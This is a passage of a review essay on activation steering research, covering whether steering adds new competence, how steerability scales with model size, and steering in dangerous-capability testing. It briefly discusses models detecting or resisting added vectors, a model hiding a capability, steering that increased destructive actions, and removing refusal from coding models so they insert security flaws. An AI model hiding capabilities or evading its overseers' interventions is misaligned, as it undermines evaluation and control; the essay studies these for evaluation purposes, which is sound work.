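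The solved example had led the model to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and the vector reversed this. Qwen could evidently add and multiply small numbers when it took one step at a time. A prompt that asked for the steps might have worked as well, but Mack and Turner don't report that comparison. Their scoring was also generous, because it accepted the right answer anywhere in the text as long as it appeared in one of three set phrases. On the training prompt, for example, the steered model first guessed 80 and then worked out the correct answer, 99.

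Working step by step doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Mack and Turner also trained small changes to the model's weights, which act like steering vectors that vary with the input. One of these changes made Qwen explain its arithmetic in Portuguese on every version of the problem they showed. With a = 8 + 2 and b = 9 + 1, the model added 8 to 9 and answered 17.

Ordinary vectors help reasoning much less when there is no obviously better mode to switch on. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) automatically built difference-in-means vectors from questions a model had answered correctly or incorrectly. In one version, they subtracted activations on the model's own wrong answers from activations on the right answers to the same questions. Averaged over three models, their methods improved scores on all 15 tests of bias, moral judgement and alignment. On two science tests and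 a law school admission test, the vectors helped a distilled DeepSeek model but had negligible or inconsistent effects on the other two models. Averaging over many questions probably loses the details that matter for any one of them, as with the facts of Marie Curie's life.

### Combining a base model with a reasoning model

Reasoning models write a long chain of working before they answer. Developers make them from base models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering to investigate what each kind of training adds. They studied nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model made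 from it, in three steps:

1. They looked for kinds of reasoning step. They ran each reasoning model on about 12,000 exam questions, averaged its activations over each sentence of its working, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The versions they used had only 5 to 15 features, so each feature stood for a broad kind of step, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result.
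2. They trained a vector for each kind of step in the base model. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and found the tokens where the two models would have continued differently. They then optimised the vectors to make the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model had written. A small extra network learned how strongly to steer at each token.
3. They combined the two models into a hybrid. Both models process the text so far, and if they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies a kind of step from the reasoning model's activations. The matching vector then steers the base model, which writes the next token.

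They measured success as the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The last column averages recovery over MATH500 and two other sets.

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
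| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | −2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | −3% |
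| Qwen2.5 14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 20% |

Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. The 11% appears to include the model that had both kinds of training, since the four pairs with only distillation average about 8%. The 76% averages over a wide range. The smallest pair recovered nearly everything, but its gap on MATH500 was only 9 points. The 7B and 32B pairs recovered around 90% on GSM8K (school word problems), but only 50% to 60% on MATH500.

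### Did the base models already know how to reason?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning its base model already has. Their control experiments on two pairs show that the vectors have a specific effect. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in these pairs. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse, and choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery to between 20% and 28%.

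The base scores may also understate what the models can do. Without steering, the 32B Qwen model solved 69% of the GSM8K problems, fewer than the 14B model (77%) and slightly fewer than the 7B model (about 72%). The largest model is unlikely to be the worst at school arithmetic, so its base score probably reflects how it answered more than what it could do.

However, the reasoning model takes part in every answer. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, and the reasoning model would write 56. The disagreement triggers steering at exactly the token where the base model was going to make a mistake. Even if the vector contains no information about multiplication, pushing the model away from its first choice there is a useful hint. A base model that solves a problem with such hints has shown some skill, but less than one that solves it alone.

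Venhoff and colleagues reply that the steering is too sparse to pass on answers, because the hybrids in the reinforcement learning group steer only about 5% to 12% of tokens. But that amount of steering doesn't rule out substantial help. Steering 12% of the tokens in a 500-token solution means 60 interventions. A choice among ten vectors can carry up to 3.3 bits, so 60 choices could carry about 200 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. The vectors would be a clumsy way to spell out a number, though, because they stand for kinds of step.

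This help seems to matter. In a control for timing, steering at random tokens instead of at disagreements reduced recovery to 28% in the 32B pair and below zero in the 1.5B pair. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning substantially changes the next-token probabilities at only a small fraction of tokens. It also describes a test in which the base model writes most of the text, but a few tokens are sampled from the trained model. Running this test at the tokens where Venhoff's hybrids steer would show how much the vectors add beyond the benefit of intervening where the base model needs help.

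The hybrid results are good evidence that base models can carry out many reasoning steps when something else decides which kind of step to take and when, but weaker evidence that they can organise a solution alone. Using a classifier on the base model's own activations to decide when to steer would test this directly.

### A backtracking signal that the base model doesn't use

A lack of competence in the base models is unlikely to explain the low recovery for distillation. Three of the pairs share the base model Qwen2.5 32B, which solved 81.8% of the MATH500 problems with vectors from the reinforcement learning pair but only 66.4% with vectors from the distilled pair. The higher score shows that the model could do more of the mathematics than it did with the distilled pair's vectors. Either it lacks the way of reasoning that the distilled model learned from its teacher, or the vectors capture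 that way of reasoning badly. Venhoff and colleagues favour the first explanation but acknowledge that their optimisation may be at fault.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in the same Llama pair that shows no average recovery in the table. A model backtracks when it abandons its current approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They ran text written by the distilled model through both models and made a backtracking vector from each model's activations at layer 10. They used activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the change of approach, since these might reflect its cause.

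The steering vectors from the base model and the distilled model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both made the distilled model backtrack more often, but neither made the base model backtrack. The base model's vector didn't directly make words such as "wait" more likely, so the distilled model's later layers must have turned it into backtracking. Ward and colleagues infer that distillation connected a signal already in the base model to a new behaviour.

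The finding fits the low recovery for this pair well, because a steering vector can supply the signal but can't add a connection that the later layers lack. It would also explain how distillation can reuse what a base model already has and still add something that steering can't reproduce. The base model has part of what backtracking requires but, as far as the methods tested can show, not the competence to backtrack. A prompt with worked examples of backtracking, or "Wait" written into the text, might still have brought it out.

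One direction in one pair can't explain all the distillation results. Ward and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" instead of measuring accuracy, so they would have missed a base model that backtracked in other words. The direction was also active in much text without backtracking, and they think it is only one of several signals involved. Venhoff and colleagues give an example in which the steered Qwen2.5 32B checks its result, rejects it as too low and then finds the right answer. All four base models in their reinforcement learning group are from the Qwen2.5 family, so part of the difference from Llama may come from the model family rather than the kind of training.

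### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used no reasoning model. They added one vector at every layer of a base model and trained only these vectors, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They then applied the same vectors to every token of every problem. The results look dramatic, since two base models that had got almost nothing right scored close to their fully fine-tuned versions, and in one case higher. The last column gives the unsteered score that Venhoff and colleagues found for the same base model.

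| Model and test | Base | Trained vectors | Full fine-tuning | Base, as measured by Venhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH500 | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 32.3% |

The two sets of base scores differ so much because the studies used different prompts and grading. Sinii and colleagues counted an answer only if the model put it in a marked box, which a base model may not do even when its answer is right. Most of the apparent gain on GSM8K therefore came from the vectors teaching the models to present answers in the expected form. Measured against the other study's higher base score, the small Qwen model gained about 22 points instead of 73. On MATH500, Llama with trained vectors scored lower than the unsteered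 Llama did in the other study.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by the same group, traced some of the remaining gain to the first word of the answer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single trained vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, mostly by raising the probability that the answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the word was "Step", and adding it beat the last-layer vector when the model always chose its most probable token. Adding one word can't teach a model mathematics, but it can start a solution in a form that the model continues well.

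Sinii and colleagues argue that the success of their vectors supports the view that the base models already had the reasoning skills. This is circular, because their working assumption is that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. Unlike difference-in-means vectors, these vectors were also trained on thousands of problems with known answers, and in Llama 3.1 8B they contain about 131,000 numbers in total. That is a tiny fraction of the model's eight billion weights, but it is enough to hold some new information.

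Training the vectors without outside answers would remove part of this doubt. *Label-free steering* (2026) sets up such training, with a reward that depends only on the model's own attempts. Any gain from this training would have to come from skill the model showed at least some of the time, or from the effects of reinforcing that skill.

### Vectors from a stronger model

Vectors taken from a model's own activations are unlikely to supply knowledge the model lacks. In *EXPERTSTEER*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead took vectors from another model, often a specialist in medicine, finance or mathematics. They say that this transfers the specialist's knowledge, which would be a direct counterexample to the necessity claim.

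They first trained a classifier to separate the specialist's activations on text from its field from those on other text, and extracted the direction that mattered most for the separation. If the two models' residual streams had different lengths, a second network converted the direction to the right size. They then added it to the target model at a few layers. The table compares some of the results with fine-tuning the target on examples from the same field:

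| Target model and test | Target alone | Specialist | Target, steered | Target, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical exam questions | 45.6% | 73.9% | 53.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical MMLU questions | 31.8% | 87.0% | 33.9% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 86.8% | 91.6% | 88.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics MMLU questions | 25.5% | 25.1% | 32.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, a financial test (FPB) | 76.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 74.6% |

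Even the 8-point gain on the medical exam, the best evidence that steering can add new knowledge, may only reflect better use of medical knowledge Llama already had. The classifier learned to distinguish medical text from other text, so the vector probably represents something like "this is about medicine". The same vector is used for every question, so it could hardly supply the different facts that each one requires.

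The last two rows are even harder to explain as a transfer of knowledge. On the mathematics MMLU questions, the specialist scored near chance, yet its vector raised Llama's score by more than 6 points. On the financial test, the specialist scored 12 points lower than the model it improved. A simpler explanation is that the vector changed how the target model answered, though Wang and colleagues take the financial result as a sign that steering discovers additional knowledge. The Gemma row also fits the simpler explanation, since fine-tuning raised Gemma's score by 20 points and steering raised it by only 2.

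There is some evidence that a steering vector may transfer knowledge between models. On the medical MMLU questions, a vector that Wang and colleagues made from Llama itself raised Llama's accuracy by 2 points, while one made from a medical specialist model raised it by more than 5, so the source of the vector matters. Medical training may only give the specialist a cleaner direction for medicine, but the experiment can't rule out a small transfer of content. Researchers could test for such a transfer by teaching the specialist some invented facts and checking whether its vector lets the target model state them.

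Balasubramanian and colleagues also moved vectors between models. They subtracted a model's activations under an ordinary prompt from its activations when told to reason step by step, then used a linear map to convert the difference for another model. With a vector from Qwen1.5 14B, the 7B base model's score on a mathematics test rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, slightly above the 18.2% that the instruction-tuned 7B model reached when told to work step by step. However, they found that moving a vector from a small model to a large one usually gave a larger relative gain than the reverse. If vectors mainly carried skill, the more capable source should have helped more. Gains were also larger where the target model already had more of the ability, as we would expect if steering elicits it.

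### What new competence would look like

Single attempts are a poor way to find the limits of what a model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used repeated attempts instead. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

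pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate from 1% to 60% makes it much more reliable at something it could already do, whereas it would have gained a new skill if its true success rate had been zero before training.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. In contrast, a distilled 7B model stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested.

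Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers checked some of the reasoning by hand. Of 25 GSM8K problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. The contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation also matches Venhoff's results. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to make existing skill more reliable, an effect that vectors can partly imitate, while distillation adds something beyond existing skill.

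The pattern has exceptions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested models on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The 7B base models overtook their trained versions as the number of attempts grew, but the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. The paper also notes that pass@k depends on the sampling settings, so it can't give the exact limit of what a model can solve.

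Ordinary reinforcement learning compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from problems that the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore picks a few problems near the limit of the base model's ability and adds guidance from a teacher until some attempts succeed, then applies reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did, as we would expect if the teacher had supplied reasoning that the base model lacked. Steering vectors trained with the same kind of reward can also learn only from problems that the model sometimes solves.

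The gains from steering described above are all in accuracy per attempt, so we can't tell from them whether steering added a skill or made an existing one more reliable. A fairer test would start with problems that the base model never solves in hundreds of attempts. Researchers would then steer the model with a vector not trained on those problems, without a stronger model helping during the answer, and check whether any correct answers were guesses. They would also need to give the unsteered model the best available prompt, because a model that has the skill can still fail hundreds of times if it answers without working through the problem.

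Even a strict version of this test can't prove that a skill was absent. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below about 1.2%. More failed attempts would lower that limit, but never to zero, and with an extremely large number of attempts even random typing would produce a correct solution. The best evidence for new competence would be a steered model that reliably solved many problems that prompts, light fine-tuning and a thousand attempts had all failed to solve.

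## Whether larger and more capable models are easier to steer

A more capable model knows more languages, facts and methods, so a steering vector can bring out more from it. It also tends to be larger, and the extra layers after the vector could dilute or counteract its effect. Some studies have found larger models easier to steer, some have found them harder, and others have found no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the steering layer and strength.

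### Conflicting results

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that larger models were harder to steer. They made contrastive vectors for refusal in the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2, then added each vector at one layer at a time while the model chose between a refusing and a complying answer. The largest effect they could get, y, shrank with the number of parameters in billions, x:

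y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so nearly all of the decline is between the 7B and 13B models. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit almost any three points that fall and then level off, so the fit is weak evidence for a law. Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models may "drown out" the vector, but they did not test this.

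The decline may partly be a ceiling effect. In the 13B model, Panickssery and colleagues found that the refusing answer had a probability of 0.78 without steering. Adding their vector raised it to 0.86, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56. Ali and colleagues likewise found that steering away from refusal had more effect than steering towards it at every model size. They attribute this to safety training, which they say had already pushed the models towards refusal.

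Billa seems to find the opposite in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data at different sizes:

| Pythia model | Concepts counted as steerable | Average rise in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 1.1 points |
| 410M | 6 of 23 | 3.8 points |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 2.2 points |
| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 3.0 points |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 3.7 points |

The middle column gives a predicted count of steerable concepts. Billa counts a concept as steerable if its linear accuracy exceeds 0.1 at some layer. The last column gives the measured effect of steering, which more than triples from the smallest model to the second smallest and then does not rise further. Linear accuracy is high mainly on prompts that a model already answers correctly, so the predicted count probably grows because larger models know more of the answers.

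The third result comes from Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*. They steered Gemma 2 models with sparse-autoencoder features related to refusal, and recorded the lowest strength at which each feature raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20, 12% of the features in the 2B model never reached that threshold, compared with 3% in the 9B model. But the larger model has more layers, so layer 20 is about halfway through it and more than three-quarters of the way through the smaller one. At similar relative depths, the order reverses:

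| Model and layer | Depth | Features that never reached the threshold | Average strength the others needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% | 3.4 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 48% | 3% | 4.3 |
| 2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% | 3.8 |
| 9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% | 4.8 |

Even at layer 20, the features that worked in the larger model needed somewhat more steering strength on average. These four rows could support either conclusion.

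Testing more models doesn't by itself settle whether larger ones are easier to steer. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried three steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The methods' effectiveness varied widely, and many models showed no improvement.

### One strength, different doses

A steering strength of 1 does not mean the same thing in two models. What matters more is how large the added vector is compared with the activation it joins, and both lengths vary from model to model. In the following example the lengths are invented, but the resulting doses at strength 1 are the lowest and highest that Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured across five Qwen 3 models:

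| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical activation | 100 | 200 |
| Length of the steering vector | 12 | 54 |
| Dose at strength 1 | 12% | 27% |
| Dose at strength 2 | 24% | 54% |

Suppose the two models differ only in the lengths of their vectors and activations and respond identically to a given dose. Suppose also that steering works best at a dose of about 25% and damages the text beyond that. At strength 1, model B is close to the best dose and model A gets less than half of it, so B looks easier to steer. At strength 2, A is close to the best dose and B produces damaged text, so A looks easier.

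Neither Ali and colleagues nor Billa set the steering strength as a proportion of the activation's length, so differences in relative strength could have produced some of their trends. The same problem can arise between layers of a single model. Khan and colleagues report that a fixed strength had about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B as at layer 22, and they attribute the collapse of the output at layer 24 to this difference.

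Wu and colleagues examined the problem in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They made difference-in-means vectors for concepts such as Paris. They first applied a common recipe to the five Qwen 3 models from 0.6B to 14B. They used a raw steering strength and a fixed layer, and measured success by the probability of a single target token. The effect rose steadily with model size, which a researcher could easily have reported as an ability that emerges in larger models.

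They then made the comparison fairer in three ways. First, they scaled the vector to a fixed share c of the activation's length:

h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and dividing v by its length leaves only its direction. Second, they measured how much steering raised the log-probability of words for the target concept relative to words for a matched concept, such as Tokyo when the target is Paris. Third, they used some of the concepts to choose each model's layer and steering strength, and measured the effect on the others.

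A concept passed if its vector favoured its own words, the matched concept's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. The table compares pass rates at a fixed setting, based on eight concepts, with pass rates at the chosen settings, based on 24:

| Qwen 3 model | Passed, fixed setting | Passed, chosen setting | Effect, chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
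| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

The fixed setting steered each model at a layer two-thirds of the way through. Steering worked best at about four-fifths of the depth in every model, so the fixed layer was always too early. Someone testing only that layer might have concluded that steering stops working as models grow.

With the chosen settings, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes zero, so Wu and colleagues found no significant trend, though they can't rule out a moderate rise. Going from 0.6B to 14B takes about 4.5 doublings, which would add about 1.4 at the best estimate, or 3.3 at the top of the interval, to an effect that averages 12. By comparison, the effects in the 1.7B and 4B models differ by more than 10, and within the 8B model, the average effect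 was 20.4 for object vectors and 7.5 for abstract-idea vectors.

The interval is probably too narrow for a general claim about size. It comes from resampling the concepts, so it doesn't account for the uncertainty from having only five models, each from its own training run. In another analysis, with three test prompts per concept instead of six, the slope was again 0.31, but the interval ran from −2.87 to +4.05.

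Wu and colleagues say that correcting any one of the three choices (the raw strength, the fixed setting or the measure of success) makes the original rise disappear. Their breakdown supports this best for the measure of success. When they compared the target's words with those of a matched concept, the slope was no longer significant, even with raw strengths and a fixed setting. All four combinations in the breakdown used this comparison, so they can't show what either of the other two corrections would do alone.

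Scaling by length doesn't guarantee equal doses either, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because later layers may respond differently to vectors of the same relative length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors of equal length in a Llama and a Qwen model. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.82, compared with between −0.32 and 0.09 for four comparison vectors. In Qwen, the intended vector's effect was 0.54, and three vectors made for other purposes had slightly larger effects. A random vector's effect was only 0.18, so Qwen's response depended on something in the vectors but wasn't specific to the task.

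### Separating size from competence

Even if larger models were clearly easier to steer, that wouldn't show that competence was the reason. Larger models usually know more, but they also have more layers, longer activation vectors and often different training. In some results on reasoning and honesty, steering worked better in smaller models. Among the hybrids of base and reasoning models, the smallest pair recovered the largest share of the gap between its two models, and one method for making models more truthful worked less well above 7B parameters.

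Researchers also need to distinguish how far a vector moves a model from how good the resulting answers are. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) compared the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 2 on four undesirable behaviours, including flattery and toxicity. They wanted varied examples for training safety classifiers, so they combined three scores: how strongly an answer showed the behaviour, how coherent it was and how varied its vocabulary was. Across 16 combinations of behaviour and method for making the vector, the small model scored significantly higher in eight and the large one in two.

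The small model also scored higher on behaviour alone, so it seems to have both changed its behaviour more and produced more useful text. But the researchers added the vectors at every layer, using the same range of strengths in both models, so the amount of steering probably differed. The behaviours, such as flattery, also require little knowledge, which gives a larger model few chances to use its extra competence.

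Competence matters more when answers can be right or wrong. In the earlier comparison of steering with simple prompting, the 70B Llama model was much more accurate under steering than the 8B model, and its accuracy fell less relative to prompting. This doesn't mean that the vector moved the larger model more easily.

A better test would hold size constant and vary the model's knowledge. Researchers could steer copies of the same model saved at different points in training. The number of layers stays the same while knowledge grows, but they would have to make new vectors for each copy, because training also reorganises a model's representations, as seen in the BLOOM checkpoints. A cleaner method, which takes more compute, is to train two models of the same size on the same text, but remove a particular language or subject from one model's training data. If steering depends on competence, it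 should work less well in that model for the missing language or subject, and about equally well in both models for everything else.

The reverse test would compare a small and a large model on tasks where both score the same under the best available prompt. Any remaining difference in steering would then have more to do with size or how the models represent the task. Either test would need doses scaled to each model, layers and strengths chosen on separate examples, and a fairly large sample. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a rise of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models as they used.

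### Steering the largest models

Steering still works in much larger models. Srivastav switched four of them, including Qwen 3.5 27B, completely from English to Chinese and back. Each model had at least one combination of layer and strength that worked in each direction. Since all four switched completely, the result doesn't show which was easiest to steer.

Wu and colleagues found significant effects in all five of their models with 24 billion parameters or more. The effect was 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B but between 4.5 and 7.1 in the other four, which is near or below the weakest result among the smaller models. These low effects could mean that steering weakens with size, but the researchers may have missed better settings because they tried only two layers and three strengths on the large models. Within families, the effect falls from 11.0 in Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 in the 70B version, but rises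 slightly from Gemma 2 9B to 27B.

Evidence from the leading laboratories shows that steering can affect frontier models, but not how its effect changes with size. Billa describes work by Anthropic researchers who represented 171 emotion concepts as directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the model's behaviour with them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering towards negative ones reduced them. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

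Anthropic also planned to use steering in a released model. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, described hidden safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models. The safeguards would make the model less effective at such work through altered prompts, steering vectors or small changes to its weights. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, recounts that after strong criticism Anthropic replaced the hidden measures within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model. The plan suggests that Anthropic thought steering could make a frontier model perform worse, which is a different and easier task than making it perform better than it otherwise could.

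### Recovering from steering in mid-answer

Larger models might look harder to steer if they can correct the effects of steering, even when the vector has its full effect at first. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by steering models towards topics unrelated to the question. Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probabilities while a vector steered it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, though this still included a stray reference to the physics of light.

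Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of its answers, and 3.8% of all its answers both restarted and improved. In Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, fewer than 1% of answers did. None of 7,892 answers without steering restarted. McKenzie and colleagues set the strength for each vector so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, which makes the effects of steering more comparable than a fixed strength would.

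Size is only one possible explanation for the difference. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model about 41% of the way through its layers and the others between 48% and 62%, so the 70B model had a larger share of its layers left in which to recover. They also counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a smaller model that drifted back to the question without comment. They say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

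The model can restart an answer just by reading the text so far, without detecting the steering vector. When the researchers gave the unsteered 70B model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Steering therefore makes the model worse at both restarting and recovering.

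Earlier on-topic text only partly explains why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under continued steering, the model's output scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance when it had no earlier text to build on. It scored 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The wording of the correction may guide the model better than ordinary text does, or the act of correcting may engage other processes inside the model.

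Telling the 70B model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. The instruction had less effect on smaller models. McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8B model on examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. The training may have taught the model to attempt corrections without teaching it to make good ones, or the steering vector, which was still active, may have limited how good any correction could be.

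### Detecting a steering vector

Other researchers have asked models directly whether they can detect an added vector, but the answers can mislead. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to answer "yes" when asked about an injected thought, but also raised the likelihood of "yes" by the same amount when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater. The apparent detection in this model was only a general shift towards "yes", though the paper notes that larger models may not have the same problem.

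*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports that open models detected vectors added to their activations at moderate rates and never claimed to detect one when there was none. Base models lacked this ability. Training on preferences between answers could produce it, but ordinary fine-tuning on examples did not. Post-training is therefore at least as plausible as size in explaining why some models can detect added vectors.

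Studies of detection in much larger models have not shown that it improves steadily with size. *Latent Introspection* (2026) worked mainly with a 32B Qwen model and repeated only some of its tests on 70B and 72B models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models still became less coherent as steering strength increased.

A model can learn to detect steering without becoming better at resisting it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes fine-tuning seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect steering. The best model detected it 95.5% of the time on concepts left out of training, with no false alarms. Yet on a test of factual questions, steering affected the models 4 to 25 percentage points more after training than before.

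## Using steering to test for dangerous capabilities

Developers and government institutes test models before release to see whether they could help someone do serious harm, such as attacking computer systems or developing biological weapons. To be dangerous in this way, a model must both comply with harmful requests and be competent enough to give useful help. A model that gets the biology wrong is of little use to an attacker, even if it agrees to every request. If it knows the biology but refuses to share it, it is safe only as long as it keeps refusing.

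Steering mainly changes a model's disposition. A steering vector can make a model more compliant, gloomier or more flattering, but there is no good evidence that it can supply missing expertise. Evaluators can therefore use steering to find out what a model could do if an attack or further training changed its disposition. What they can learn depends on why the model did badly without steering.

| Why the model does badly | Is the competence there? | What steering can reveal |
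|---|---|---|
| It refuses | Often | How well the model does once it complies, or an underestimate of this |
| It hides the capability | Yes | That the capability exists |
| Later training suppressed the knowledge | Often, at least in part | How much knowledge survived, at a minimum |
| The knowledge was never in its training data | No | Nothing, though a weak test may suggest otherwise |

### When the model refuses

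A model that refuses a task and a model that can't do it both score zero. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) separated refusal from inability in a family of Qwen coding models. They gave each model 70 safe pieces of Python code and asked it to introduce a well-known security flaw, to produce labelled examples for training flaw detectors. They then permanently changed the models' weights to remove their tendency to refuse, and asked again. This wasn't steering, but like steering, it didn't teach the models how to do the task.

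| Model | Code samples | Refused at first | Flaw added, before | Flaw added, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Long | 0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3B | Short | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B | Long | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7B | Short | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14B | Long | 100% | 0% | 88.3% |
| 14B | Short | 100% | 0% | 96.7% |

The 14B model looked the least capable at first, but it was at least as capable as the others. On the long samples, the 7B model had already succeeded in about 81% of the cases it didn't refuse, so most of its gain came from applying the same skill to the cases it had refused. The 3B model had hardly refused anything, and it gained nothing. In many of its failures, it copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the program.

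Carleo and colleagues conclude that removing refusal unlocks only capabilities the model already has. Damage from removing refusal can't explain the 3B model's low scores, because the unaltered model scored about as low. But they used only one prompt format, and a better prompt or some fine-tuning might have shown that the 3B model could do more.

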